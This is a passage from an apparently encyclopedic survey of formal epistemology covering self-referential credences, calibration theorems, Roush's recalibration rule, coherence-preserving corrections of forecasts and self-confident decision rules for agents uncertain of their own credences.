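Such propositions can also arise in ordinary life. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts a case from Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is too bad at acting to fake this. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. Nothing in the story is paradoxical, and the boss may well know Alice's credence. But if Alice understands the situation and is coherent, she can't know her own credence.

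In 2013, Michael Caie instead used the conflict to argue against requiring coherence, and he revised the usual arguments for coherence to match. One of those arguments holds that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. On Caie's revision, as Campbell-Moore describes it, the agent considers only how accurate her credences would be in the worlds that could be actual if she adopted them. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between her credences in s and its negation and their truth values.

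| Credence in s | Credence in not-s | Truth of s | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | true | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The 0.5 in the first row is the best score any coherent pair can get, and the 0.25 in the second is the best score any pair can get. So by this standard, Annie should be 50% confident of s and certain of its negation. Campbell-Moore shows that revised standards like this can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. I think this counts against the standards. They reward Annie for choosing a credence because of its effect on whether s is true, when she has no evidence to support it. Campbell-Moore suggests that Annie should instead judge possible credences by their expected accuracy, calculated from her current credences.

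Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects to banning sentences like s because the standard ways of doing so also ban harmless sentences, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which generalises over everything Billy might believe. A remark can also refer to itself by accident. Suppose Smith is running for prime minister and says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was partly about itself.

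Campbell-Moore keeps the sentences and restates introspection. The new principle requires an agent to be certain that her credence in a sentence is at least x only when it is *true* that it is. The theory of truth comes from Saul Kripke, who allowed some sentences, such as "this sentence is not true", to be neither true nor false. Similarly, Annie's credence in s has only a range of values, and neither "it is at least 0.5" nor its negation counts as true, so the principle does not apply. The drawback is that some laws of probability fail for such sentences. For example, Annie may not be certain that Kripke's sentence is either true or not true.

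Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgement about s. Suspending judgement could be hard to sustain if it means having no credence at all. Alice would not have a credence of at least 0.5 that she will be promoted, so she would be promoted. If she noticed that she was suspending judgement, she would have excellent evidence that she would be promoted.

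### Knowing one's credence to within any margin

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano and colleagues kept both coherence and self-reference by weakening introspection very slightly. As Campbell-Moore explains, their version of introspection applies only to open intervals. If an agent's credence in a sentence is strictly between a and b, she is certain that it is strictly between a and b.

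This determines Annie's credence in s. It can't be 0.4, because 0.4 is strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, so she would be certain that her credence was below 0.5, and therefore certain of s. It can't be 0.7 either, because she would then be certain that her credence was above 0.6, and therefore certain that s was false. Her credence must be exactly 0.5. Every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides of it, so Annie can be certain that her credence is between 0.4999 and 0.5001 and still be only 50% confident that it is below 0.5. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that a coherent credence function can obey their principle for all sentences at once.

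The weakening has the strange consequence that Annie can be confident that some whole number has a property while having credence 0 that any particular number has it. For every whole number n, she is certain that her credence in s is within 1/n of 0.5. But she is 50% confident that it is below 0.5, and so at least 50% confident that it differs from 0.5 by at least 1/n for *some* n. Her credence that such an n is among the first million, or the first billion, is still 0. The Gaifman condition rules this out. Campbell-Moore notes that the construction violates it as badly as possible, since for some property the agent is certain that a number has it but, for every finite list of numbers, has credence 0 that any number on the list does.

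*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent agent who follows the weakened principle can give positive probability to her own coherence together with an internal version of the principle. Samet's agents were all certain that they were introspective, sometimes wrongly, whereas these agents must be certain that they fall short, even though they approximate introspection almost perfectly.

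Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), replaced exact self-knowledge with an approximate form that an algorithm can achieve. A logical inductor is an algorithm that revises its credences in mathematical statements day by day, such that no efficiently computable trader who bets with those credences as prices can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The statements can be about the algorithm's own credences. For any sequence of statements that a computer can generate efficiently, if the inductor's credence in the statement for day n is inside an interval by some margin, then on day n it is almost certain that the credence is inside. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as the days pass.

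Garrabrant and colleagues consider, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when the algorithm's credence in it on day n is below 0.5. They prove that the credences in these sentences converge to 0.5 as n grows. A trader could win every day by buying the sentence at any price below 0.5 and selling at any other price, but the definition excludes this trader because it admits only traders whose purchases vary continuously with the price. A trader that meets this condition and switches from buying to selling at 0.5 has to trade in very small amounts near that price. The algorithm lacks full coherence as well as full self-knowledge, since its credences need to obey the probability axioms only in the limit.

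### Which propositions about the agent an algebra can include

Jeffrey let agents rank propositions of any kind, so we might want an algebra that includes every proposition about the agent's own credences. But no set of worlds can include a world for every possible state of mind. With four worlds, fifteen propositions could be true, but the agent has at most four different credence functions, one per world. So most of those propositions are not the strongest thing the agent is certain of in any world. Adding more worlds, even infinitely many, doesn't help, because by Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than members.

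Self-reference imposes a different limit. Campbell-Moore points out that sets of worlds lack the sentence-like structure needed to construct a proposition about itself. If the agent is introspective at every world, no set of worlds consists of exactly those at which her credence in that set is below 0.5. A theorist can therefore assume perfect self-knowledge without contradiction, because the model leaves out the proposition that would cause one. But Alice's promotion is an ordinary event, so a model of Alice should include it, along with her certainty about how her boss decides, and in such a model she can't also be introspective.

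The problem also arises in Bolker's algebra, even though it excludes propositions about exact credences. The algebra can still include "My credence in promotion is below 0.5", because that covers a range of values. Alice is certain that this proposition is true if and only if she is promoted. Since Bolker drops whatever the agent is certain is false, it becomes the same proposition as "I am promoted".

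Christiano's solution isn't available in Bolker's framework either. For each n, Bolker's algebra would drop the proposition that Annie's credence in s differs from 0.5 by at least 1/n, because she is certain that it is false. It would then have to drop the disjunction of all these propositions, even though she gives that disjunction a credence of at least 0.5. More generally, Bolker's continuity axiom ensures that if an agent is certain of each proposition in an infinite sequence, she is certain of their conjunction. If Alice were certain, for every n, that her credence in promotion was within 1/n of its actual value, she would be certain of the exact value, and the contradiction would return.

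There must therefore be some margin, however small, such that she isn't certain her credence lies within it. In the clock example, the margin is large. When the hand is at 2, the viewer's credence that it is at an odd position is 2/3, but she is 2/3 confident that this credence is only 1/3.

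## What to believe on learning that one's confidence is miscalibrated

A forecaster can satisfy every axiom of the representation theorems and still be badly wrong about the weather. Joseph Kadane made this point in a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), where he imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. Her beliefs are coherent, but within a few days she will probably see something she was sure couldn't happen. The axioms constrain only how her attitudes fit together, so unexpected weather can't make her violate them.

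Dawid proved that in a wide range of cases a coherent forecaster can't give any credence to being miscalibrated, so she can't allow for such errors in advance that way.

### Dawid's theorem

The theorem applies to a forecaster who meets four conditions:

1. She has a single probability function over all the ways the weather might go, and each forecast is her credence given what she knows that day.
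2. Before each forecast she learns whether the previous day was wet, and she never forgets anything.
3. She checks her forecasts on a set of test days. She may choose them by any rule, as long as she can apply it to a day before knowing that day's weather. (If she could pick out the dry days afterwards, anyone's forecasts would fail.)
4. The test days go on for ever.

Such a forecaster is certain that the gap between her average forecast and the proportion of rainy days will shrink to zero as the number of test days grows. For example, if she tests the days on which her credence in rain is close to 0.6, she is certain that close to 60% of them will be rainy in the long run.

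The proof treats her errors as winnings in a fair game. Her error on a day is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. Since the forecast is her credence, she always expects an error of zero. Dawid divides the error on the *n*th test day by *n* and adds up the results. The expected square of this running total never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A standard theorem about fair games then implies that the total almost certainly converges to a finite value, which is possible only if the average of the original errors tends to zero.

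A forecaster can be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated and still be wrong. Suppose she treats rain as the toss of a coin of unknown bias, and after *r* wet days out of *n* she forecasts rain with probability (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose also that half of all days are wet, and that 90% of wet days are followed by another. Her forecasts approach 50%, which is calibrated over all days but 40 percentage points too low on days after rain. She had given probability zero to a persistent error of this kind.

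The first and third conditions also assume some self-knowledge. To test the days on which her credence is near 0.6, she has to know each morning whether her credence is near 0.6. The viewer of the unmarked clock lacks this knowledge. If someone sets the hand at random every day, she has credence 2/3 that it is at 1 or 3 only when it is at 2. So she can be certain, before the first glance, that the hand will be at neither 1 nor 3 whenever she has this credence. Her credences are coherent each day, but Dawid's proof doesn't apply to her because she can't identify the days on which she has credence 2/3.

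### Why correcting oneself looks incoherent

Suppose the forecaster has given rain a credence of 0.6 on 400 mornings, and it rained on 320 of those days. The obvious lesson is to move to 0.8 the next time she arrives at 0.6. Dawid objects that she already knew the record when she arrived at 0.6 this morning. If 0.6 is her credence given everything she knows, then 0.8 is a second probability for the same event on the same information. In her view, the 400 days were like independent draws with a 60% chance of rain, so the record is an extraordinary coincidence that has no bearing on today's forecast.

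Dawid found it hard to accept a theory in which a coherent forecaster gives her own miscalibration probability zero, because miscalibration is common. He concluded that a forecaster should treat her probability function like a computer forecasting system, using it while it works and modifying or replacing it when it fails. He admitted that this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts. He also wondered whether some coherent probability function might stay calibrated whatever happened, but Oakes (1985) proved that none does.

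Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. He added that the forecaster's probability function already contains her response to every possible record, so she has no reason to change it when one of them occurs. This is right about a forecaster who has such a function, but Kadane also thought that no human could write one down. A real forecaster looks at the charts and comes up with 60%, usually without working through her past results. In that case her record is new information, and she isn't answering the same question twice when she moves to 80%.

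The difficulty also disappears when people don't learn the outcomes as they go. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider an assessor who gets no feedback and judges a set of events to be exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference to her. She expects to be calibrated on them if and only if she also thinks they are independent. General-knowledge quizzes are a natural example. Dorst reports in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that 200 people who guessed which of two American cities was larger were 75% confident on average and right 45% of the time.

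Suppose someone taking such a quiz is 75% confident of every answer. She thinks her accuracy on such questions is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. Her credences are coherent, since the two rates average to 75%, yet she is certain that she is miscalibrated and doesn't know in which direction. If she then marks the first hundred answers and finds 60 correct, ordinary conditioning lowers her credence in each remaining answer to about 60%.

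### Roush's rule

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, proposes a general rule for cases like this, called Cal. Write PR for objective probability. Then

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

If you have credence x in q and learn that the objective probability of q is y when you have that credence, your credence in q should become y. Roush's example is a witness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If people in her position are right 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 70%. The rule can also raise her confidence if she learns that she has been underconfident.

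Roush derived Cal from the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. The first derivation inferred "q has probability y" from "my credence is x" and "q has probability y when my credence is x". That inference is valid only if the agent's having that credence is itself objectively probable. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) avoids the inference by using a conditional version of the principle due to Peter Vranas. Given that B is true and that the chance of q given B is y, one's credence in q should be y. Cal is the case in which B is "my credence in q is x". Like the Principal Principle, Cal applies only when the agent has no evidence about q that the objective probability leaves out. If the witness later sees John's alibi on film, for example, her credence should no longer be 70%.

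Cal can't apply to someone who is certain both of her credence and of the mismatch, because her credence in q would have to be x and y at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with the slightest uncertainty about either can coherently attribute a large mismatch to herself. The probability axioms alone do allow this, but Cal is much more restrictive, for the same reason as in the case of the forecaster who thought she was an optimist about sunshine. If the witness follows Cal and is 99% sure that her credence is 0.95 and that such witnesses are right 70% of the time, her credence that John did it must be about 0.7. If it is 0.95, she violates Cal, so conditioning on the research won't necessarily take her to 0.7.

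The rule works when the agent didn't already know about the mismatch. Before reading the research, a witness who follows Cal and knows that her credence is 0.95 can assign a probability of at most 1/6 to the hypothesis that such witnesses are right 70% of the time. This limit holds even if she thinks the only alternative is that they are always right. When she reads that the rate is 70%, conditioning lowers her credence from 0.95 to 0.7.

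Often one learns only that one's confidence may be miscalibrated. Roush considers a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel for another fifty miles, then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair her judgement without her noticing. Suppose this happens to half the people at that altitude. If her calculation left her 95% confident, and an impaired pilot's answers are right only half the time, her new credence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

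After the witness corrects her confidence from 0.95 to 0.7, she might wonder how reliable she is at 0.7, and so on without end. Roush answers that each further correction needs its own evidence. To correct the 0.7, we would need a record of witnesses who had corrected themselves from 0.95 to 0.7, and few such records exist.

### Conditioning, or keeping the levels apart

The pilot's case is harder for ordinary conditioning than this arithmetic suggests. Before take-off, she can ask how confident she should be of having enough fuel, given certain gauge readings and a shortage of oxygen when she reads them. Her oxygen level has no effect on the fuel, so she should be as confident as she would be given the readings alone. If she later conditions on the readings and on being at an altitude where she would be short of oxygen, the altitude will make no difference. This is why conditioning seems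 unable to explain the effect of such evidence, as Steglich-Petersen observes in *Higher-Order Defeat and Doxastic Resilience*.

Philosophers have responded by changing the rule for updating credences. *Bayesianism and self-doubt* compares self-doubt to memory loss and recommends returning to the credences one had at an earlier time. Talbott (2016), in *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning*, corrects a credence according to how often the cognitive process that produced it is expected to be right, and presents this as a principle outside the probability calculus. *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat* (2026) proposes a rule that generalises conditioning, using a Gaussian model of how agents assess themselves.

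Conditioning works better if we change what she conditions on. Before take-off, she can also ask how likely it is that she will have enough fuel given that her calculation *comes out* that way while she is short of oxygen. She should be much less confident under this condition, because an impaired pilot often gets that answer when the tank is too low. But she then has to set aside the gauge readings and rely only on the result of her calculation. If the readings logically settle the question, the probability axioms require her to be certain of the answer once she is certain of the readings, so if she were coherent and conditioned on them, the result would not change her confidence.

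Others accept that the altitude should not change her confidence in the fuel. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, argues that the standard way of justifying rational requirements by their accuracy supports this steadfast position. The pilot may then be confident of the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports such confidence. Dorst calls theories that allow this combination "splitting" theories, since they place few or no constraints on how opinions at the two levels relate. His example is a student whose correct proof still entails the answer 427 after a teaching assistant wrongly says that the answer is way off.

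One strange consequence is that the pilot would have to regard her confidence as a lucky accident. Another is that she could build up a record of good judgement without ever checking the tank, by counting each such accident as a success.

Much of this dispute doesn't bear on miscalibration, though. Dorst separates evidence that one's opinions are unreliable from evidence that they are irrational, and the uncharted warm current made the forecaster's credence miscalibrated without making it irrational. A record of 320 wet days out of 400 is evidence that her credence is unreliable, and it is also evidence about rain. If she accepts the record as a guide to tomorrow but stays at 0.6, she will sell tickets for 61 cents each while expecting them to pay out 80% of the time. She can't defend those sales by saying that the record is only about her.

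Sliwa and Horowitz look for an intermediate position in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence, which in fact supports q. Anton concludes q and Ana concludes not-q, and both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On Sliwa and Horowitz's principle, both should have credence 0.6 in q, because the evidence favours q. This gives Anton credit for reasoning well, but Ana can't follow the principle because she doesn't know which side the evidence favours. If the 60% rate also holds at the credence each started with, Cal gives Anton credence 0.6 in q and Ana credence 0.6 in not-q, which both can work out.

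### Correcting one proposition at a time

Cal corrects a single credence. Applying the same correction to each of several credences separately can make a coherent agent incoherent.

Suppose the forecaster learns from a long run of yes-or-no questions that she is too extreme, and that the right correction is

x → 0.5 + 0.6(x − 0.5)

On yes-or-no questions, the corrected credences still add up to 1. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain become 0.56 and 0.44. But suppose she divides the dry days into cloudy and sunny ones, with credences of 0.6 in rain, 0.2 in a dry, cloudy day and 0.2 in a dry, sunny day. These become 0.56, 0.32 and 0.32, which add up to 1.2 and expose her to a sure loss.

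A better-chosen curve wouldn't help. Suppose a correction depends only on the number x and keeps every coherent set of credences over three exclusive cases coherent. Then the corrected value for "cloud or sun" must always equal the sum of the corrected values for cloud and for sun. The only function with values between 0 and 1 that does this and leaves certainty at 1 is the one that leaves every credence unchanged.

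The curve also can't be an accurate record of her three-way forecasts. On days when she gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, exactly one of the three cases comes true. If the first comes true 56% of the time, the other two come true 22% of the time on average, not the 32% shown by the curve. Cal therefore makes no recommendation here, incoherent or otherwise, because its conditions can't all be true together. Roush finds the same problem in disagreements between equally reliable people. If two friends work out different shares of a restaurant bill, they can't both be more than 50% likely to be right, so nobody can condition on the supposition that they are.

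The forecaster could repair her credences in several ways.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate corrections | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Divide each by the total | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Subtract the same amount from each | 0.493 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Mix with past frequencies | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Machine-learning engineers often divide by the total when a classifier chooses among many categories and they have corrected each one as a separate yes-or-no question. The results add up to 1 but may no longer be calibrated. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) proposes corrections that take the division into account. Dividing also makes the forecaster's confidence in rain depend on how she describes dry weather. It is 0.56 if she treats all dry days alike and 0.467 if she separates cloudy days from sunny ones.

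Subtracting the same amount from each corrected credence gives the coherent credences closest to the separate corrections. Their squared error is lower by about 0.013, whatever the weather turns out to be. But they also depend on how the outcomes are described, and they may still be miscalibrated despite scoring better than an incoherent forecast.

The last row adds 60% of her original credence to 40% of the past frequency of each kind of weather, here 0.5 for rain and 0.25 each for cloud and sun. A weighted average of two probability functions is always a probability function, so this repair is coherent however she divides up the days. The original correction failed because it used the same mixture with a past frequency of 0.5 for every proposition. That frequency may be about right for a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, but three exclusive cases can't each happen half the time.

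Other methods correct all the categories jointly. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, use a function linear in the log odds. For instance, halving the log odds between each pair of categories would change odds of 3:1:1 to about 1.73:1:1, or probabilities of 0.464, 0.268 and 0.268. To tell whether halving is right, we need the forecaster's record on three-way forecasts, not just on yes-or-no questions.

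### Treating a report as an instrument reading

A more general approach treats the whole forecast as a reading on an instrument. A thermometer can be useful even if its readings are false or in the wrong units, as long as they vary with the temperature in a known way. Similarly, the forecaster's neighbour can consider how often the forecaster issues a given forecast before each kind of weather, and update on the fact that she has issued it.

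Suppose the neighbour has records of 1,000 days, on 250 of which she gave rain, cloud and sun probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Days with this forecast | 140 | 55 | 55 |
| How often this forecast precedes such weather | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Neighbour's credence after the forecast | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The same, in a dry season | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

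To get the fourth row, the neighbour multiplies the prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 by the figures in the third row, which gives 0.14, 0.055 and 0.055, and then divides each product by their total, 0.25. The new credences are coherent because they come from a single update, and here they match the repair that used past frequencies.

The last row starts from a dry season, in which the three kinds of weather have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The same forecast leaves the neighbour 24% confident of rain, because it is only slightly more common before rain than before dry weather. This assumes that, for each kind of weather, the forecaster issues this forecast equally often in every season. If she adjusts for the season herself, the neighbour needs a separate record for each season.

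*The Fallacy of Calibrationism* (Isaacs 2021) argues that matching credence to reliability relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. The neighbour would commit this fallacy by applying the 56% to the dry season. Cal doesn't involve the fallacy if the objective probability in its condition already reflects the season, but a calibration curve from another season doesn't supply that probability.

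Roush thinks we should treat our own beliefs as we treat other people's, as evidence whose value depends on how reliable the believer is. The forecaster can follow the neighbour's method, but she, unlike the neighbour, has seen the charts. If she starts from a credence that already reflects them and then updates on her own forecast, she counts them twice. She has to start from what she would believe without the charts, and use the forecast in place of what they show.

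### A bad credence or a bad report

The neighbour's method works without any assumption about what the forecaster believes. For the same reason, it can't reveal what she believes. Suppose it rains on 65% of the days when she announces 80%. At least four explanations fit:

- Her credence is 0.8, and she reports it correctly. The credence is too high.
- Her credence is 0.65, which is calibrated, and she exaggerates it by 15 points.
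- Her credence is 0.6, which is slightly too low, and she exaggerates it by 20 points.
- Her credence is 0.8 on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half, and both are calibrated, but on three days in eight, at random, she announces the wrong one of the two figures. When she says 80%, it rains on 5/8 × 80% + 3/8 × 40% = 65% of days.

In the last case she never exaggerates on purpose, and her beliefs are accurate. But it also rains on 55% of the days when she says 40%, so she looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Psychologists often find this pattern in people's stated confidence, and random errors in reporting can produce it even when people's beliefs are accurate.

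The neighbour can ignore the difference and use 65%. The forecaster can too, if she bases her correction on what she would announce. It rains on 65% of the days when she announces 80%, so when she would announce 80%, her credence should be 0.65 under all four explanations. But if her credence was already 0.65 and she concludes that her credences are 15 points too high, she will lower it to 0.5 and start making worse bets.

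With more days of forecasts and weather, an observer could measure the curve more precisely but still couldn't distinguish between the explanations. That requires evidence of her credence other than her announcements, such as her choices between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a marked ticket is drawn. If 70 of 100 tickets are marked, she prefers the bet on rain at a credence of 0.8 and the draw at 0.65 or 0.6. Marking 62 tickets instead would distinguish 0.65 from 0.6. Repeating the choices on days with very similar charts would show how much of the variation is random.

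An observer can't tell from choices alone why a forecaster's or language model's report of 80% is wrong. To find out, the observer can change the incentives for reporting while keeping the charts and ticket choices the same. If the forecaster says 65% once a scoring rule pays her for reporting her real credence, she was probably adjusting her forecasts to suit her audience. If she understands the payment but still says 80% and still prefers 70 tickets to a bet on rain, she is probably mistaken about her own credence.

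## How to choose when unsure of one's own credences

A forecaster who is mistaken about her own credence still has to decide where to hold the party. According to standard decision theory, she should maximise expected utility using her actual credences, whether or not she knows what they are. If her credence in rain is 0.6, the garden has an expected utility of 4 and the hall 3. She should therefore book the garden, even if she thinks her credence is 0.8, which would make the hall better.

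An agent who is mistaken about her own credences will find the theory's advice harder to follow, but the advice still applies to her. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that a theory that applied only when people were sure of their credences, utilities and options would not apply to any decision an ordinary person has ever made. Their objection to the standard advice is that it is sometimes wrong.

### Bets that nobody in her position could win

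In their example, Jane (not Carr's Jane) has a credence of 0.5 in rain. She accepts a bet that wins her $2 if the day stays dry and loses her $1 if it rains, and it rains. She was unlucky, since someone with the same credences, utilities and options would have won on a dry day.

Suppose that Jane is only 50% confident that her credence in rain is 0.5. She accepts a bet that loses her $1 if her credence is 0.5 and wins her $2 if it is anything else. By her own credences, this bet also has an expected gain of 50 cents. But she loses whether or not it rains, because her credence is in fact 0.5, which guarantees the loss.

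Isaacs and Levinstein propose a principle, Anti-Futility, that forbids the second bet. Under this principle, a rational agent never chooses A over B if A must turn out worse than B, holding fixed her decision situation (her actual credences, utilities and available acts). This is stronger than the rule against dominated acts, which forbids only acts that do worse in every possible state. Jane's second bet isn't dominated, because it would pay if her credence in rain were 0.3, but Anti-Futility rules it out because her actual credence isn't 0.3.

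Uchii used a similar loss to argue that such an agent is incoherent, whereas Anti-Futility implies only that she chooses badly. Roush attributes such losses to a lack of knowledge, not to irrationality, and compares them to losing a bet on a coin hidden under a cup. That seems right about Jane's beliefs. But a rule for choosing must depend on her credences, which already settle that she will lose, whereas it can't depend on how a hidden coin landed.

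### A loss in every world

In that example, someone who offered Jane the bet to profit from it would need to know her credence. Christensen raised the same difficulty for the three bets against a self-doubter. Isaacs and Levinstein give another example that avoids this difficulty.

Jane's credence in rain is now either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The table gives her credences in the four possible worlds in each case.

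| | Rain, her credence is 0.6 | Dry, her credence is 0.6 | Rain, her credence is 0.4 | Dry, her credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence in rain is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| If her credence in rain is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In every world, a bookie offers her the same two bets. Each costs 25 cents and pays $1 if she wins.

- *The rain bet* pays if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4.
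- *The dry bet* pays if it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6.

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6. She has credence 0.3 that the rain bet will pay and 0.2 that the dry bet will. At 25 cents, the rain bet has an expected gain of 5 cents and the dry bet an expected loss of 5 cents, so she buys only the rain bet. But the rain bet pays only if her credence is 0.4, so she loses 25 cents. If her credence is instead 0.4, the figures are reversed, so she buys only the dry bet. That bet pays only if her credence is 0.6, so she again loses 25 cents.

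The bookie makes 25 cents in every world without knowing anything about the weather or about Jane. Jane's credences are coherent, so no set of bets that she would accept in any one world loses in all of them. She loses because her choice of bet depends on her credence, and in each world her credence leads her to choose the bet that loses there. Since she is certain of the table, she can work out in advance that the standard rule will cost her 25 cents and that refusing both bets would cost her nothing. Yet the standard rule forbids her to refuse both, because one of them has an expected gain of 5 cents.

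Jane's loss is harder to blame on ignorance in the way Roush suggests. The bettor on the hidden coin loses reliably only to someone who has looked under the cup, but Jane loses to a bookie who knows less about her than she does. She also follows Roush's principle of No Gratuitous Interference. When her credence in rain is 0.6, it stays at 0.6 on the supposition that her credence is 0.4, and vice versa. The principle may protect her from an ordinary Dutch book, but not from these bets.

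She is open to these bets because she doesn't trust her own credences, in the sense that Dorst and colleagues defined. When her credence in rain is 0.4, she gives rain only 0.4 even on the supposition that her credence is at least 0.6. Isaacs and Levinstein report that any expected-utility maximiser is open to such a set of bets if there is some world in which she doesn't trust her own estimates. They don't conclude that she must trust herself. If her credences are as opaque to her as a stranger's, she may have good reason to be suspicious of them.

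### Choosing as if one knew

Their solution is to change the rule for choosing. The standard rule, in Savage's form, tells an agent to choose the act *a* that maximises the sum, over all worlds *w*, of

P(*w*) × *u*(*a*, *w*)

where *u*(*a*, *w*) is the utility of doing *a* in *w*. The rule that Isaacs and Levinstein call self-confident replaces this with

P(*w* | D) × *u*(*a*, *w*)

where D is the proposition that her decision situation is what it actually is. She ignores every world in which her credences, utilities or options are different, even if she gives those worlds most of her credence.

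Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 0.6. Conditional on her having that credence, the rain bet has no chance of paying, and the dry bet has a 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 probability of paying. She buys the dry bet, with an expected gain of 15 cents. If her credence is 0.4, she buys the rain bet by similar arithmetic. In every world, she makes the opposite choice from the one she would make under the standard rule.

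| | Rain, her credence is 0.6 | Dry, her credence is 0.6 | Rain, her credence is 0.4 | Dry, her credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | −25 cents | −25 cents | −25 cents | −25 cents |
| Self-confident rule | −25 cents | +75 cents | +75 cents | −25 cents |

She can still lose, but only because of the weather. Whichever credences she has, they give an expected gain of 25 cents for following the self-confident rule in all four worlds.

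The two rules agree about anything independent of Jane's decision situation, such as a plain rain ticket, and differ most over bets on her own mind. The self-confident rule doesn't require her to know D. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a robot called Hal, whose designer can't make it certain of its own credences but can choose how its credences lead to acts. The designer could make Hal discard worlds in which its credences differ from its actual ones, and Hal would then act as if it had the self-knowledge it lacks. One could object that the designer needn't stop there, since an agent that acted as if it were certain of its height would do better at bets on its height. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that credences, utilities and options are already inputs to decision theory, and height isn't. They accept that building an agent whose acts depended on its height might be a good idea, if someone could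 do it.

### What Good's theorem supports

Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can either choose now or first learn the answer to some question at no cost. Good proved that, by her present credences, waiting has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one if some answer would lead her to a better act. This is because the act that looks best now will still be available later, and she will abandon it only for one that then looks better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

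The theorem applies even if nobody learns anything. It also compares choosing with an agent's present credences to choosing with those she would have if she conditioned on the true answer. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 0.6. Her best choice by her present credences is to buy the rain bet, with an expected gain of 5 cents. If an assistant who knew her credence chose for her, using her present credences conditional on that fact, the assistant would buy the dry bet if her credence was 0.6 and the rain bet if it was 0.4. By Jane's present credences, those purchases have expected gains of 15 and 35 cents, or 25 cents on average. That is 20 cents more than she expects from choosing for herself.

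However, the assistant always starts from Jane's current credences, whereas the self-confident rule starts, in each world, from the credences she has in that world. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that she will expect this to help, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge. For example, suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6, but she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5, and she gives rain 0.6 conditional on either. If her credence were 0.5, she would give rain 0.8 conditional on her credence being 0.6, and 0.2 conditional on its being 0.5.

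A rain ticket now costs 45 cents. She buys it with either credence under the standard rule, which gives her an expected gain of 15 cents. She would refuse it under the self-confident rule if her credence were 0.5, because she would then be using the 0.2. That refusal would be a mistake by her actual credences, and it halves her expected gain to 7.5 cents. She has no reason to disobey the self-confident rule today, since she would buy under both rules. But she has a reason not to want to follow it whatever her credences turn out to be, and Hal's designer has to choose a rule that Hal will follow whatever Hal's credences turn out to be.

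Good's theorem also assumes that acts and states are independent, which they aren't in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. If you are 90% confident that she predicted correctly, taking only the opaque box has a desirability of $900,000 by Jeffrey's rule, and taking both has a desirability of $101,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever they are.

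Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. If you follow Jeffrey's rule and see the contents, you will take both boxes, whatever the contents are. A predictor who foresees this will have left the opaque box empty. If you don't see the contents, you will take only the opaque box and probably find the million. So a follower of Jeffrey's rule pays to remain ignorant, which Good's theorem would rule out if it applied.

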